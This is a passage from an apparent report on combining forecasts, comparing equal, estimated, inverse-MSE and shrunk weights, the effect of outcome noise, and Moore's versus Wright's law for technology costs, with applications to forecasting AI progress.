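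The three-forecast example shows how much a change in the forecasts' relative accuracy can increase error. Suppose a forecaster has a long enough record to know the optimal weights exactly, and then the first and third forecasts swap accuracy, so their error standard deviations become 1.5 and 1.0. The old weights now give an MSE of 1.75, and a forecaster who had picked the first forecast would have an MSE of 2.25. Equal weights still give 1.12, because a simple average doesn't depend on which forecast is more accurate.

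The 2001 US recession was a real case of this. Stock and Watson found that housing starts, orders for new capital equipment and consumer sentiment, all previously reliable indicators, gave no early warning. Stock prices, unemployment claims and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates did predict slower growth, though not how sharp the slowdown would be. A forecaster who based the weights on earlier recessions could easily have favoured the wrong group. A combination of the indicators' forecasts did somewhat better than an autoregression.

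One response is to estimate the weights from recent errors only. The weights can then adapt to changes in accuracy, but they are estimated from less data. In the example, if accuracy has not changed, the expected MSE is 0.99 with all 28 past errors and 1.38 with only the last seven. Adapting is therefore worthwhile only if changes in accuracy are large and last long enough for the new weights to be useful.

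If estimation error is the main problem, a forecaster can start with equal weights and rely more on estimated ones each year as the record of past errors grows. But if the indicators' accuracy is unstable, equal weights may remain the better choice indefinitely. The speed-up in AI test scores since late 2024 may have changed which indicator is most accurate, which is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

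### Rules between equal and estimated weights

A forecaster can use some of the record without estimating every variance and correlation. The simplest way is to ignore the correlations and weight each forecast by the inverse of its past MSE, so a forecast with half the MSE of another gets twice the weight. The weights are then all positive and fairly stable. Smith and Wallis recommend this method to anyone who estimates weights.

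In the example, knowing the variances exactly would give weights of 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21 and an MSE of 1.01. That is 9% above the optimum, but estimating these weights adds much less to the MSE than estimating the optimal ones. By a large-sample approximation, the expected MSE is about 1.04 with seven past errors and 1.02 with 20. This rule beats estimated optimal weights until about 23 past errors are available.

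Simulations by Claeskens and colleagues support the same conclusion. When the two forecasts were equally accurate, inverse-MSE weights did almost as well as equal weights. When the forecasts differed most in accuracy, these weights achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement from also estimating the correlation.

How much this rule can lose depends on the correlations. Claeskens and colleagues give an upper limit on the ratio of its MSE to the optimal MSE, for the case where the variances are known:

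(a + b)² / (4ab)

Here a and b are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which summarise how strongly the errors move together. In the example they are 2.2 and 0.4, so the limit is 1.92, far above the actual ratio of 1.09. As the correlations increase, b approaches zero, so the limit rises.

The rule also doesn't account for overlap between forecasts. For example, three equally accurate forecasts might include two versions of the same compute trend, whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, and a benchmark trend whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 with those of each compute forecast. Inverse-MSE weighting gives all three equal weight, so the compute forecasts get two-thirds of the total. If each forecast has an MSE of 1, the combination has an MSE of 0.62. Averaging the two compute forecasts first, then averaging the result with the benchmark forecast, reduces the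 MSE to 0.59, which is almost exactly the optimum. To do this, the forecaster only needs to know that the two compute forecasts are near-copies and doesn't have to estimate any correlation.

Another option is trimming, which means leaving out some forecasts, such as those with the worst records, and averaging the rest. In the example, dropping the third forecast and averaging the other two gives an MSE of 0.97, lower than that of the best single forecast. A forecaster may drop the wrong forecast, but this raises the MSE less than relying on the wrong single forecast because the average still contains two forecasts. After seven errors, the expected MSE from dropping the forecast with the worst record is between 1.04 and 1.09.

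A trimmed mean instead leaves out the highest and lowest forecasts, so it needs no data on past errors. With three forecasts, that leaves only the middle one, the median. Wang and colleagues cite work by Jose and Winkler that favours trimmed means when forecasts vary widely. Trimming protects against one absurd forecast, but it can also discard the only forecast that is right. Studies disagree about whether the mean or the median is more accurate, and Stock and Watson's results supported the mean.

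The third option is shrinkage, which moves each estimated weight part of the way towards the equal weight:

shrunk weight = λ × estimated weight + (1 − λ)/m

λ lies between 0, which gives equal weights, and 1, which leaves the estimated weights unchanged. Suppose seven past errors give estimated weights of 1.10, 0.35 and −0.45, and the three forecasts are 168, 172 and 180. The estimated weights produce a combined forecast of 164, which is lower than all three because of one large negative weight that may well be due to chance. With λ at 0.3, the weights become 0.56, 0.34 and 0.10, and the combined forecast is about 170.5, compared with 173.3 under equal weights.

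The best λ balances two costs. Let G be the amount by which the MSE of equal weights exceeds the optimal MSE, and L the amount that estimation adds. Under the assumptions of the exact formula,

expected MSE = MSE* + (1 − λ)²G + λ²L

The expected MSE is smallest when λ = G/(G + L). In the example, G is 0.20 and L is 0.46 after seven errors, so the best λ is 0.30 and the expected MSE is 1.06. After 20 errors, L falls to 0.11, the best λ is 0.65, and the expected MSE is 0.99. Shrunk weights can therefore beat the best single forecast after 20 errors, while unshrunk weights need 27.

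The forecaster doesn't know G, which depends on the same variances and correlations as the optimal weights. Estimating λ from the record brings back some of the estimation error that shrinkage was meant to remove, but a forecaster can instead fix λ in advance. Setting it to one half gives an expected MSE of 1.09 after seven errors and 1.00 after 20, and beats equal weights from seven errors onward. After four errors, the expected MSE is 1.43, so λ should then be close to zero.

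The table gives the expected MSE of each rule in the three-forecast example. The last column assumes that the record is long enough to remove estimation error and that the forecasts' accuracy does not change.

| Rule | After 7 errors | After 20 errors | Very long record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Pick the forecast with the best record | 1.12–1.26 | 1.07–1.09 | 1.00 |
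| Estimated optimal weights | 1.38 | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| Inverse-MSE weights, ignoring correlations | about 1.04 | about 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Drop the worst record, average the rest | 1.04–1.09 | 1.00–1.01 | 0.97 |
| Shrink halfway to equal weights | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

After seven errors, the three intermediate rules all beat equal weights, estimated weights and picking. Much of this advantage depends on the gap in accuracy between the forecasts, as the third's errors are 50% larger than the first's. If the three were equally accurate, equal weights would be optimal, inverse-MSE weights and shrinkage could only add error, and trimming would discard a useful forecast. A forecaster with seven errors can't easily tell which situation applies, because tests of accuracy have little power with so few errors.

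Professional economic forecasters seem closer to being equally accurate. Timmermann, Genre and colleagues (2013) combined forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, using trimmed means, weights based on past performance, estimated optimal weights and shrinkage. For GDP growth and unemployment, only a few of these methods beat the simple average. The forecasters see much the same data, and noise in the outcome affects all their errors alike, so G is probably small and even a modest estimation error can exceed it. Forecasts based on compute, benchmarks and algorithmic progress may differ more in accuracy. If they do, there is more to gain from weighting them, but the forecaster still has only a few yearly errors to estimate the weights from.

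## How noise in the outcome limits the gain from weighting

The gain from weighting also depends on how much of the outcome is noise, meaning change that no forecaster can predict today. Next year's index score will contain some noise, for example from a new training method or a measurement error in the index. The signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of the predictable part of the outcome divided by the variance of the noise, so at a ratio of 0.5 the noise has twice the variance of the predictable part.

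Estimation error can explain the combination puzzle only if the gain from optimal weights is small enough for that error to cancel it. Elliott (2011), in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, shows that the gain is small relative to the total forecast error when the outcome is noisy.

### The part of the error that no weights can remove

The predictable part of the outcome is the best forecast that anyone could make with all the forecasters' information put together. Each forecaster has only some of that information, so each forecast misses the predictable part by an error of its own. If v is this own error and u is the noise, then

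error of forecast i = vᵢ − u

Suppose the best possible forecast of an index is 168, the compute trend gives 170 and the outcome is 174. The trend's own error is +2 (170 − 168), the noise is +6 (174 − 168), and the total error is −4 (170 − 174).

A combination with weights that sum to one has the error

Σwᵢ(vᵢ − u) = Σwᵢvᵢ − u

All of u remains, whatever the weights. It is also uncorrelated with the own errors, because any available information that predicted u would belong to the predictable part. With σ² for the variance of the noise and V(w) for the variance of the weighted own errors, the MSE is therefore

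MSE = σ² + V(w)

The weights affect only V(w), so the same weights minimise the MSE at every level of noise, and more noise does not make the optimal weights more equal.

Now let A be the value of V with equal weights and B its value with optimal weights. The relative loss from averaging is

(σ² + A)/(σ² + B) − 1 = (A − B)/(σ² + B)

More noise increases the denominator and leaves the numerator alone, so the relative loss shrinks towards zero. (If equal weights are optimal, A equals B and the loss is zero throughout.)

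Noise also raises the error correlation. Two forecasts whose own errors have variances of 1 and 5 and a covariance of 0.2 have an error correlation of 0.09 without noise. With a noise variance of 49, the correlation is 0.95, although the forecasts differ from each other as much as before. A high error correlation may therefore mean only that the outcome surprised everyone. Elliott notes that forecasts of the dollar–yen exchange rate commonly all fall on one side of the outcome. This may also be due only to noise, since forecasts that lie evenly around the predictable part of the outcome can still all be too low. The correlation of about 0.82 among Batchelor and Dua's economists could come from such surprises, from shared data and methods, or from both.

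In Elliott's model, anything that all the available forecasts miss equally acts like noise, even if someone with better information could have predicted it. No weighting of the existing forecasts can correct this shared error, but adding a new indicator might.

### A simulation with three forecasts

Elliott simulated three forecasts whose own errors have variances of 1, 5 and 5, with covariances of 0.2. The optimal weights are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, far from equal. He drew 80 periods of errors, estimated the weights from the first 40, and forecast the next period. He then re-estimated the weights each period from all the earlier ones. He repeated this 10,000 times for each level of noise.

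The table combines his results with the exact MSEs for known weights. A positive loss means that averaging did worse than weighting.

| Standard deviation of noise | MSE, best single forecast | MSE, equal weights | MSE, optimal weights | Loss from averaging, weights known | Loss from averaging, weights estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 0.80 | 69.4% | – |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.36 | 1.80 | 30.9% | 26.2% |
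| 2 | 5.00 | 5.36 | 4.80 | 11.6% | 7.6% |
| 3 | 10.00 | 10.36 | 9.80 | 5.7% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 17.00 | 17.36 | 16.80 | 3.3% | −0.4% |
| 7 | 50.00 | 50.36 | 49.80 | 1.1% | −2.5% |

Averaging always loses to known optimal weights, but it beats estimated weights once the standard deviation of the noise reaches about 3.8. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts - On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights*, give the formula that explains this reversal. The absolute gain from optimal weights is A − B, here 0.56, at every level of noise. But estimating the weights increases the MSE by a percentage of its total, which includes the noise. With 40 to 79 past errors, the exact formula for estimation error gives an average increase of about 3.7%, which is 0.07 when the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and 1.84 when it has a standard deviation of 7. Subtracting this increase from the gain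 reproduces all the simulated losses in the table.

The noisier the outcome, the harder it is to estimate the weights accurately. In the regression that estimates them, the noise cancels out of the gaps between forecasts but stays in the errors, which makes the relationship between the two harder to measure.

Testing whether the optimal weights differ from equal weights is a poor guide to whether weighting is worthwhile. Elliott also ran this test in the simulations, at the 5% level. With a noise standard deviation of 4, it rejected equal weights in 36% of the simulations, even though averaging was slightly more accurate. Those rejections were correct, because the optimal weights were unequal, but the test doesn't measure whether using estimated weights reduces the error.

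### Noise does not make the average beat the best forecast

Elliott compares averaging with weighting, not with the best single forecast. In his design, the best single forecast beats the average at every level of noise. The average's MSE is always 0.36 higher, because the noise adds the same amount to both. As a share of the best forecast's MSE, this gap falls from 36% to 0.7% as the noise increases. When the noise has a standard deviation of 7, the RMSE is 7.07 for the best forecast and 7.10 for the average, so the choice barely affects the total error.

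Noise also doesn't change whether a simple average of two forecasts beats the better one, but it makes this harder to check. Without noise, the average of the first two forecasts in this design would win only if their error correlation were below −0.45. The correlation is 0.09, so the average clearly loses. With a noise variance of 49, the limit rises to 0.92 and the correlation to 0.95. The average still loses, but a small mistake in the estimated correlation would reverse the conclusion.

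Noise makes it harder to identify the best forecast in advance. In this example, picking one forecast beats averaging only if the chance of picking the best one is above 91%, whatever the noise level. With normally distributed errors and no noise, seven past errors are enough, because the best forecast then has the best record at least 95% of the time. With a noise variance of 49, each weaker forecast has a 38% chance of having a better record than the best one after seven errors, so the chance of picking correctly is at most 62%. Reaching 91% takes well over 100 past errors.

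A noisy outcome favours averaging the indicators over picking the one with the best short record, but the noise never makes the average better than the best forecast. A forecaster who has a good reason besides the record to trust one indicator should still expect it to do slightly better than the average.

### The evidence from economic forecasts

Elliott tested his argument on seven quarterly US series by forecasting one, two and four quarters ahead. More distant outcomes usually contain more noise. For example, if each value of a series is 0.9 times the previous value plus a random shock, the noise variance is 1.8 times as large at two quarters as at one, and 3 times as large at four.

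He combined three models: a random walk with steady growth, an autoregression and a form of exponential smoothing. The table gives the loss from averaging relative to estimated weights, so a negative number means averaging was more accurate.

| Series | One quarter ahead | Two quarters ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | −0.2% | −4.5% | −12.7% |
| Investment | −3.9% | −8.3% | −10.1% |
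| Consumption | −3.5% | −4.9% | −26.4% |
| Government spending | 0.3% | −0.9% | −8.9% |
| Imports | −1.9% | −1.1% | 0.9% |
| Unemployment | 14.1% | 12.2% | 2.6% |
| Inflation | 7.3% | 6.2% | −4.1% |

In every series except imports, averaging did better relative to estimated weights when forecasting four quarters ahead than one. But the inflation result only weakly supports the theory, because inflation forecasts were nearly as inaccurate at one quarter as at four, so there was little extra noise to cause the change. Only one of the 21 differences, for consumption at one quarter, is statistically significant at the 5% level, which is about what chance alone would produce.

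Some of the differences are also too large for noise to explain. In the simulation, averaging never beat weighting by more than 2.5%, because noise shrinks the gain from weighting towards zero and a stable record of that length keeps estimation error small. Averaging's 26% advantage for consumption suggests another cause. One possible cause is that year-ahead forecasts made every quarter overlap, which increases estimation error. The best weights may also have changed, because the US economy became much less volatile from the mid-1980s.

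Elliott and Liao ran a larger test on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters for 1968–2019, using all 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had predicted GDP in more than 40 of the same quarters. On new forecasts, averaging beat estimated weights in about half of the groups. Elliott and Liao also estimated the predictable part of GDP growth, to separate the forecasters' own errors from the surprises they all shared. These errors were similar in size across forecasters and mostly highly correlated.

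Elliott and Liao then generated random patterns of correlation between equally accurate forecasts, excluding those with negative correlations or negative optimal weights. When the noise was as variable as the forecasts' own errors, averaging was less than 5% worse than optimal weighting in the vast majority of cases. For seven forecasts, the possible gain from weighting was nearly always smaller than the loss from estimating the weights from 100 past errors. But when they allowed negative optimal weights, estimated weights often did better than the average. With seven forecasts, the MSE was 1.40 for estimated weights and 1.47 for the average.

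The case for averaging thus depends on the forecasts as well as the outcome. In the abstract of his 2011 draft, Elliott described the relative loss from averaging as small, but in the abstract of the published version, *Forecast combination when outcomes are difficult to predict* (2017), he wrote only that it "can be small".

### Matching the best forecast or improving on it

How much averaging loses also depends on whether the forecasts contain different information. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two situations. In "combining for adaptation", one forecast already contains nearly everything useful, so a combination can at best match it, without anyone having to know beforehand which one it is. In "combining for improvement", each forecast contains some useful information that the others lack, so a combination can be more accurate than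 any of them.

Their adaptation example has one predictor, which one forecast uses while the other repeats the historical mean. In their improvement example, two unrelated predictors have equal effects, and each forecast uses one of them. S is the signal-to-noise ratio, and the noise variance is 1. With long records, the simple average has a mean squared error (MSE) of 1 + S/4 in both examples. The best single forecast has an MSE of 1 in the adaptation example and 1 + S/2 in the improvement example.

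| Signal-to-noise ratio | MSE, simple average | MSE, best forecast (adaptation) | MSE, best forecast (improvement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 3.50 |

A forecaster hardly needs to know which situation applies when the ratio is 0.05, but at a ratio of 5, the average has more than twice the error of the best forecast in one example and about a third less error in the other.

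In the improvement example, even the average is far from the best combination. Each forecast covers only the effect of its own predictor, so adding the two forecasts recovers the whole signal and reduces the MSE to 1. Each forecast then has a weight of 1, so the weights sum to 2. Effective compute likewise counts both gains in full.

Qian and colleagues tested estimated weights by simulating both examples at 20 signal-to-noise ratios between 0.05 and 5. They fitted the forecasts on 60 observations, forecast 40 more, and scored the combinations on the last 20. One combination method regressed the outcome on the forecasts, with no restriction on the weights. Another, AFTER, shifts weight towards forecasts with better records and is designed only to match the best individual forecast.

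In the adaptation example, AFTER beat the simple average or came very close to it at every ratio. The regression did worse than the average at ratios below about 0.35. Estimation error explains this threshold. Estimating two unrestricted weights from 20 to 39 past forecasts adds about 8% to the MSE, and the average's disadvantage of S/4 reaches 8% at a ratio of about 0.32. In the improvement example, AFTER lost to the simple average because its target is the best single forecast, which the average beats. The regression beat the average at high ratios and lost to it at low ones. A study that tested AFTER alone would therefore find the combination puzzle only in the improvement example.

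### The simple average as one more candidate

A forecaster often can't tell which situation applies, so Qian and colleagues suggest treating the simple average as a candidate forecast. Their method first combines the forecasts in three ways, using the simple average, AFTER and the regression. It then runs AFTER again on the three results, which shifts weight towards whichever has the best record.

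This adds less error than estimating optimal weights for all the original forecasts. In theory, the added error from trying to match the best of K candidates grows with the logarithm of K, while the added error from estimating the best weights grows almost in proportion to K when the record is long. The second stage has only three candidates, so it adds little error.

In the simulated improvement example, the two-stage method stayed close to the simple average at signal-to-noise ratios below 0.5 and close to the regression at higher ratios. Qian and colleagues also tested the method on professional forecasts of US inflation, GDP growth and unemployment, with 13 to 19 forecasters and two ways of filling in missing answers. Compared with the simple average, the two-stage method's MSE ranged from 10% lower to 3% higher. The MSE of AFTER alone ranged from 10% lower to 15% higher, and that of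 the regression ranged from 1% higher to about eight times as high.

For AI forecasts, the problem is again the short record. Qian and colleagues gave each method 20 past periods to set its initial weights. With only four yearly errors, the second stage has almost no data to learn from, so its forecast depends mostly on the starting weights.

They also warn against calling the simple average robust. It often does well in published studies because someone has already removed the bad forecasts. In their improvement example, adding a third forecast based on an irrelevant predictor raises the average's MSE by about 43% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, but by only 1% at a ratio of 0.05. In a noisy field, a useless indicator can therefore stay in the average unnoticed for years.

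### Long horizons

Elliott concludes that averaging should be hard to beat at long horizons, because noise in the outcome accumulates. But his argument assumes that the forecasts' own errors don't grow with the horizon, which is doubtful for a trend. A forecaster who misjudges an index's yearly growth by one point is off by ten points after ten years.

In the three-forecast example, suppose the one-year own errors come from mistaken growth rates that persist, and each year adds independent noise with a variance of 49. After ten years, the variance of the noise is 10 times as large and the variances of the own errors are 100 times as large. With known weights, the loss from averaging rises from 1.1% at one year to 9.7% at ten. If the own errors had stayed the same size, the loss would have fallen to 0.1%.

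Long-range AI forecasts therefore do not automatically justify equal weights. Weighting matters little if the main risk is a surprise that affects every indicator equally. But if the indicators imply different growth rates and some are wrong, the choice of weights matters more the further ahead the forecast goes, even though there is no more past data for estimating them.

The spread of the forecasts doesn't show how much noise to expect. Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, show that total uncertainty is the disagreement among forecasters plus the variability they expect from future common shocks. Three indicators that give dates within two years of one another may therefore all miss by ten years. How well disagreement approximates total uncertainty depends on the length of the forecast horizon and how stable the environment is.

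### What relative error hides

A relative MSE compares the gain from better weights with a total that includes noise nobody could have removed. In Elliott's design, averaging leaves 69% more avoidable error than optimal weights do, whether the noise variance is 0 or 49. If a company loses $1 million for each unit of squared error, using equal weights instead of known optimal ones costs it an expected $0.56 million per forecast, whether its total expected loss is $1.36 million or $50.36 million. That is only about 1% of the larger loss, but it may be well worth saving for a company that makes hundreds of such forecasts.

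An improvement from weighting would be very hard to prove from a track record. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* finds that two sets of weights must be surprisingly different before the gap in accuracy becomes meaningful. Even the gap between the best forecast and the simple average is hard to detect in noisy data. In the same design, the expected difference in MSE reaches twice its standard error after about 150 independent forecasts without noise, but only after about 9,000 with a noise variance of 49.

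For a single forecast, such as the arrival date of AGI, better weights may make little visible difference. If the errors are normally distributed, the optimally weighted forecast is closer to the outcome than the simple average is 63% of the time when the outcome has no noise, and 52% of the time when the noise variance is 49.

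## What combination achieved in forecasts of other technologies

AI indicators rise for years at a time, unlike economic growth and inflation, which fluctuate around fairly stable levels. The closest precedents for forecasting AI are therefore forecasts of how fast a new technology spreads and its cost falls.

### Choosing among growth curves

A growth curve describes a technology that spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling. Growth is fastest at the point of inflexion, which comes at half the ceiling on a logistic curve and at about 37% of the ceiling on a Gompertz curve, another common choice.

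Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, identified 29 models that the literature suggested for technological forecasting and divided them into three classes by the timing of the inflexion point. On simulated data, they found it easier to identify a class of possible models than the best single model, so they combined the models' forecasts. The combined forecasts tended to beat those of the individual models.

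An invented example shows why the best model is hard to find. Suppose a country has 5 telephones per 100 people in year 0, 12 in year 5 and 21 in year 10. A logistic curve and a Gompertz curve can both pass exactly through these three values, so past fit can't show which is right. But their forecasts differ. The logistic curve levels off at 31 telephones per 100 people and predicts 30 for year 20, while the Gompertz curve levels off at 57 and predicts 38.

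The average of the two forecasts is 34. If one of the curves is right, the average misses by about 4 and the wrong curve by about 8, so the average has a quarter of the wrong curve's squared error. Choosing one curve then has a lower expected squared error than averaging only if the forecaster has a better than 75% chance of choosing the right one.

This is good evidence for averaging when several models fit equally well, but simulated data include only the unexpected changes that the researchers built in. In a real market, a rival product might stop a technology from spreading long before it reaches any of the fitted ceilings, and every forecast would then be too high. Real records are also short. In an earlier comparison, *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995), Meade and Islam used 25 series on telephone penetration from 15 countries. They fitted 17 models to 20 years of data and scored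 them on the following 10 or 11 years. A forecaster with only one of these series would have had about a decade of closely related errors to choose among the 17 models.

### Time and production as rival indicators

Research on falling costs compares indicators more directly. Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, Moore's law is that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year, so the only indicator is time. Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing in 1936, instead used cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time that total doubles.

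With y for unit cost, t for time and x for cumulative production, the two laws are

Moore: y = B·e^(−at)

Wright: y = B·x^(−b)

where B, a and b are constants that the forecaster estimates separately for each law and technology.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested these laws and four others on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. Each technology had 10 to 39 years of data on production and inflation-adjusted unit cost. For each year, they fitted every law to the earlier data only and forecast the cost in the later years. This backtest produced 37,745 forecast errors.

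| Law | Indicators | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best forecasts |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close behind Wright, slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual production and earlier cumulative production | Worse at long horizons |
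| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Dropped because of large, inconsistent errors |

Nagy and colleagues measured how forecast errors grew with the horizon by taking the square root of the absolute error in the logarithm of cost. This "root error" started at 0.16–0.19 and rose by about 0.025 for each year ahead. A typical cost forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten years and 2.9 after 20.

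Differences in forecast error between technologies were about ten times as large as those between laws, with beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium among the easiest technologies to forecast. Across the five laws that remained in the comparison, the root error grew by 0.024 to 0.028 a year. From the same starting error, that range corresponds to typical errors of between 2.7-fold and 3.5-fold after 20 years. The statistical evidence for preferring Wright's law to Moore's at long horizons was borderline.

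### Why using both indicators in one law failed

Neither law with two indicators beat Wright's law. Nagy and colleagues blame overfitting, which means the extra coefficient partly captured noise in the past data. Nordhaus's law fitted the past data well but forecast badly.

It combines exactly the two indicators that Moore and Wright use separately, so its failure deserves a closer look. In logarithms, it is

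log y = constant − a·t − b·log x

A regression that combines Moore's law and Wright's law models the yearly fall in log cost as a plus b times the yearly rise in the log of cumulative production. Suppose log cost has fallen by 0.10 a year while the log of cumulative production has risen by 0.20 a year. The data then fit Moore's law (a = 0.10, b = 0) and Wright's law (a = 0, b = 0.5) equally well. They also fit a = −0.10 and b = 1 just as well, although these values imply that costs would rise every year if production stopped. Small amounts of noise determine which values the regression gives.

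All three versions give the same forecast as long as production keeps growing at the same rate. If the growth rate of cumulative production halves to 0.10, they give yearly falls in log cost of 0.10, 0.05 and zero.

A simple average of the Moore and Wright forecasts also uses both indicators but avoids this problem. It is equivalent to Nordhaus's law with a = 0.05 and b = 0.25, so it gives a fall of 0.075 in the same situation. The forecaster estimates each law separately and fixes the weights at one half, so noise can't produce a large positive coefficient on one indicator and a large negative one on the other. The failure of Nordhaus's law is therefore evidence against putting two closely related indicators into one regression on a short record, as in Huang and Lee's analysis, but not against averaging, which Nagy and colleagues did not test.

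### Why the two laws miss together

Whether averaging would help depends on how similar the errors are. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared the two laws on 51 technologies. They wrote both as random walks with drift, in which the log of cost moves by a predictable amount each year plus a random shock:

Moore: change in log y = −a + shock

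Wright: change in log y = −b × (change in log x) + shock

Shocks to cost accumulate, so each forecast starts from the latest cost instead of returning to an old trend line. Lafond and colleagues estimated Moore's law and Wright's law from only five yearly changes at a time, then forecast as many later years as the data allowed. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Wright's law was slightly more accurate overall.

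(This is not fully independent of the earlier result, because both studies drew mainly on the same database, which the Santa Fe Institute compiled from published sources. Chemicals from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group make up a large part of it.)

The laws give similar forecasts because production tends to grow exponentially. If x = A·e^(gt), then time can be written as t = log(x/A)/g. Substituting this into Moore's law gives

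y = constant × x^(−a/g)

which is Wright's law with b = a/g. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. When Nagy and colleagues estimated a, g and b separately, they found that b was close to a/g across their technologies, and Lafond and colleagues confirmed this with the random-walk versions.

Annual production does fluctuate, but adding it up over the years smooths out most of the variation. Lafond and colleagues show that, if production itself follows a random walk with drift, the two variances are related approximately by

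variance of cumulative growth ≈ variance of annual production growth × tanh(g/2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. At g = 0.2, cumulative production growth has a standard deviation only about a third as large as that of annual production growth. Cumulative production thus behaves much like a calendar, even in an industry whose yearly output is erratic.

### How much averaging could gain

Lafond and colleagues plot the errors of the two laws against each other and describe them as highly correlated, but don't give a correlation coefficient. Their estimates for individual technologies allow a rough calculation. If Wright's law is exactly right and the forecaster knows future production and the coefficients of both laws, the error of Moore's law one year ahead equals the error of Wright's law plus b times the unexpected part of production growth.

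For solar modules, b is 0.38 and the growth of cumulative production has a standard deviation of 0.133, so unexpected production adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.38 × 0.133 = 0.051. The shocks in Wright's law have a standard deviation of 0.145. Combining the two gives Moore's law errors a standard deviation of 0.154, almost the same as the 0.153 that Lafond and colleagues estimated from the cost data. The implied correlation between the two laws' errors is 0.145/0.154, or 0.94.

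The same calculation gives a correlation above 0.999 for methanol, whose cumulative production grew very steadily. The correlation is about 0.7 for titanium sponge (the raw form of the metal), whose production varied much more.

Averaging two equally accurate forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.94 lowers the MSE by only 3%. If each forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 2, the average is typically wrong by a factor of 1.98.

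In the solar example, the average is worse than Wright's law. Although the two standard deviations differ by only 6%, the average would beat Wright's law only if the correlation were below about 0.89. The average's MSE is 3% higher than that of Wright's law, while the MSE of Moore's law alone is 12% higher. The optimal combination gives Moore's law no weight, because the correlation equals the ratio of the two standard deviations.

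These figures overstate how accurate Wright's law would be in practice, because both studies scored it as if the forecaster knew how much the industry would produce. This is reasonable for testing whether cost depends on production, but a forecaster asked in 2026 for the cost in 2036 doesn't have production figures for the years in between.

A forecaster who doesn't know future production can extend it at its past growth rate, but Wright's law and Moore's law then give practically the same forecast. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimate that the log of cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year. Multiplying this by b, the exponent in Wright's law, gives a yearly fall in log cost of 0.1209, compared with 0.1213 under Moore's law, so averaging the two forecasts barely changes the result. Extending production this way also brings back the error from unexpected production, which raises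 the standard deviation for Wright's law from 0.145 to about 0.154 and removes its advantage.

A 2008 study by Stephan Alberth, which Lafond and colleagues cite, found a larger gap between the laws, with cumulative production forecasting costs far better than a time trend. Alberth forecast costs after a given number of doublings of production, whereas Lafond and colleagues forecast them after a given number of years.

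### Longer records help more than averaging

Uncertainty about the rate of progress can add far more error than the choice between these laws. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, analysed Moore's law as a random walk with drift. If the yearly shocks are independent with variance K², a forecast τ years ahead based on T past yearly changes has an expected squared error of

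K² × (τ + τ²/T)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the yearly rate of progress. The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of K², and the share of that error due to misjudging the rate.

| Years ahead | 5 past changes | Share from misjudged rate | 16 past changes | Share from misjudged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 17% | 1.1 | 6% |
| 5 | 10 | 50% | 6.6 | 24% |
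| 10 | 30 | 67% | 16.3 | 38% |
| 20 | 100 | 80% | 45 | 56% |

When the forecast horizon is as long as the historical record, misjudging the rate and future shocks each account for half of the squared error. At longer horizons, misjudging the rate accounts for more than half.

Averaging forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws does little to reduce either source of error, because the same future shocks affect both and both use the same past costs to estimate the rate of progress. If those costs happened to fall unusually fast, both forecasts will be too optimistic. Lafond and colleagues derived the corresponding formula for Wright's law, which becomes identical to the one for Moore's law when production grows at a constant rate.

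Lengthening the record from 5 past changes to 16 cuts the expected squared error at ten years by 46%, while averaging two laws with a correlation of 0.94 cuts it by 3% or less. This gain depends on the old data still being relevant, and Farmer and Lafond's backtests suggest that it was. As they increased the record from 4 yearly changes to 16, errors fell roughly as they would if each technology's rate of progress and volatility were constant. By contrast, the accuracy of Stock and Watson's economic indicators in one period seemed to be a poor guide to their accuracy in the next.

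Wright's law can also benefit if production growth fluctuated widely in the past, because b, the response of cost to production growth, can then be estimated more precisely. For solar modules, this removes about 15% of the squared error that comes from estimating the trend, if average production growth stays the same. For methanol, it removes only about 0.2%. Most of the technologies are closer to methanol, so Wright's law rarely benefits much from the extra data on production.

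A forecast's accuracy also depends on its starting point. Nagy and colleagues fitted a trend line to the whole record and forecast along it, so their forecasts could be some way off even at very short horizons. Farmer and Lafond started from the latest observed cost instead and report that this was more accurate on average, especially at short horizons. This improvement doesn't require another indicator.

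### What pooling the technologies achieved

These studies did not average the forecasts from rival laws, but Farmer and Lafond combined the track records of 53 technologies. They scored 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead and divided the errors by each technology's volatility, so that errors for transistors and beer could be compared on one scale.

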